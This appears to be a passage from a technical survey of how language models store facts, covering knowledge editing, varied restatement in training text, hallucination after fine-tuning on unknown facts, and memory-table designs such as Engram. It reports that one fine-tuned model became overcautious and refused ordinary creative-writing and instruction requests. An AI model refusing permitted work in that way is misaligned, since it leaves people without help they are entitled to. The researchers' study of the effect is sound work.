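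Suppose an editor changes a model's stored location for the Boardwalk to Leeds. The model also stores the claims that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk and that they played it in Manchester. These two claims now conflict, and changing either one would make the model's answers logically consistent, but the edit doesn't determine which should change. Other consequences of an edit are only probable. When Lionel Messi joins Inter Miami, he probably moves to the United States, but a footballer can live in a different country from his club, so leaving his residence unchanged doesn't create a contradiction.

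When an edit makes a true correction, anyone can look up its consequences, such as where Messi lives. The edits in CounterFact and half of those in RippleEdits are invented facts, whose consequences can't be looked up, so some low scores on these tests may reflect a debatable answer key. That can't explain the loss of facts that no edit touched, such as the name of Prince's mother.

Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that an editor could revise. A model that imitates many writers may make conflicting claims in different roles, and an edit might change only some of them. The researchers trained a small model on artificial data derived from Wikidata and compared its probabilities after each edit with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The edited model learned the new statement, but its probabilities for related statements were far from the ideal ones. They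 could calculate these ideal probabilities exactly only because they controlled the training data, and no such standard exists for a commercial model.

### Restating facts in the training text

How the training text states a fact may matter more than editing it after training. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on only one biography of each invented person, with the attributes always in the same order. The model could reproduce the biographies word for word. But after they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered only about 10% of the questions about the other half.

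When they instead gave the model five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences in varying order, accuracy rose to about 97%. Probes suggested that this was because the varied biographies led the model to tie each attribute to the person's name, whereas a single fixed biography led it to tie each attribute to all the text before it. In terms of a key-value memory, the fixed text had produced a key that combined the name with a birth date, a birthplace and a university, but a question supplies only the name.

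Fine-tuning on questions could not make up for a lack of variation in the pretraining text. But varying the biographies of only some people also made the model much better at answering questions about people with a single biography, apparently because it had learned to attach attributes to names in general. Restating facts in varied ways does not fix the reversal curse, however.

Developers can have a model write the restatements itself. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked a model to propose ways of studying a document, such as paraphrasing it, drawing up a timeline or writing quiz questions. The model then applied them, and the researchers trained it on the results. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way on the relevant Wikipedia pages correctly answered 66% of the SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia, compared with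 16% after plain fine-tuning on the same pages.

That test shows how well the model absorbs pages that the researchers picked because they held the answers. For a broader test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of study material covering Wikipedia. It answered only 23.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but this was more than Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times its size. Restatement can evidently make up for a large difference in size.

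### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning examples often contain facts that the model has not stored, even when the developer only wants to teach it how to answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on such facts. They sorted simple questions by whether a PaLM 2 model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

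The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including questions it had been able to answer before. This increase was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping training before the model had learned most of the unknown facts avoided much of the increase.

Researchers have proposed two causes for the errors that follow fine-tuning on new facts. The model may learn a habit of answering when it has nothing to recall, or the new facts may overwrite old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of overwriting in small models trained on synthetic biographies. These models first learned the general statistics of the attributes, then stopped improving for a while as the attention circuits for recall formed, and finally learned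 facts about individuals. Confident false answers about unseen people appeared at the same time as this individual knowledge. When the models were later fine-tuned on new people, their existing knowledge deteriorated quickly. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2026 study that also attributes the errors to interference with old facts, and that reduced the damage by limiting how far fine-tuning could change those facts.

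Becker and colleagues' own experiment is more relevant to the habit of guessing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 conversations, after checking each factual claim in the answers against the model's existing knowledge. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. Otherwise they removed the claim, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little was left.

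The table shows the results when the fine-tuned models wrote biographies of 500 people. The number of unsupported claims can be calculated approximately from the other figures.

| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Unknown claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

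Training on the new data removed more than three-quarters of the false claims and half of the true ones. Almost all the biographies the model refused to write were of people about whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. On other tasks the model became too cautious. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing, and a larger share of its refusals were mistaken on questions about invented concepts. Qwen's own chat version of the model refused about as many biographies (243) but made 6,100 supported claims, so a model can refuse this often without losing so many true claims. However, Qwen's developer used far more data and further stages of training.

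To isolate the effect of unknown facts, Becker and colleagues varied their share in the training data while keeping the number of ordinary answers (1,777) and refusals (302) fixed. With only known facts, the model refused to write 214 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. With half the facts unknown, it refused 13 and 39.5% of its claims were supported, almost the same as when all were unknown (4 and 39.1%). The examples of refusal therefore had little effect unless the other examples contained only facts the model knew. Perhaps a model learns to refuse when it lacks a fact only if its training never rewards it for stating facts it doesn't know. Overwriting alone would not explain such a large change in refusals, but it could occur alongside this effect.

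### A separate memory for facts

All of these methods write facts into weights that are also used for other things. Some recent designs add a large lookup table to the model. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced some MLP layers with tables of learned keys and values. The model compares its current vector with the keys and reads only the values for the few best matches, so the table can hold up to 128 billion parameters without much extra computation. Models with these tables outperformed ordinary ones that used more than twice the computation, with the largest gains on factual questions.

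Engram, which DeepSeek introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), turns the last few tokens, such as the parts of a name, into row numbers and fetches those rows directly from a memory table. A gate then uses the context to set how much of the result enters the residual stream. In DeepSeek's tests, a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU than a mixture-of-experts model of the same size and computation. The gain was larger on a reasoning test (5.0 points), possibly because early layers no longer had to reconstruct familiar phrases.

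When the researchers switched off Engram's table, the model kept only 29% of its score on a trivia test but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, so much of its factual knowledge depended on the table. More correct answers on knowledge tests mean fewer recall errors, but these tests don't measure whether the model declines to answer when it lacks a fact. The table returns some vector for every sequence of tokens, including the name of a band that doesn't exist, and only the gate and the later layers can keep that vector from affecting the answer.
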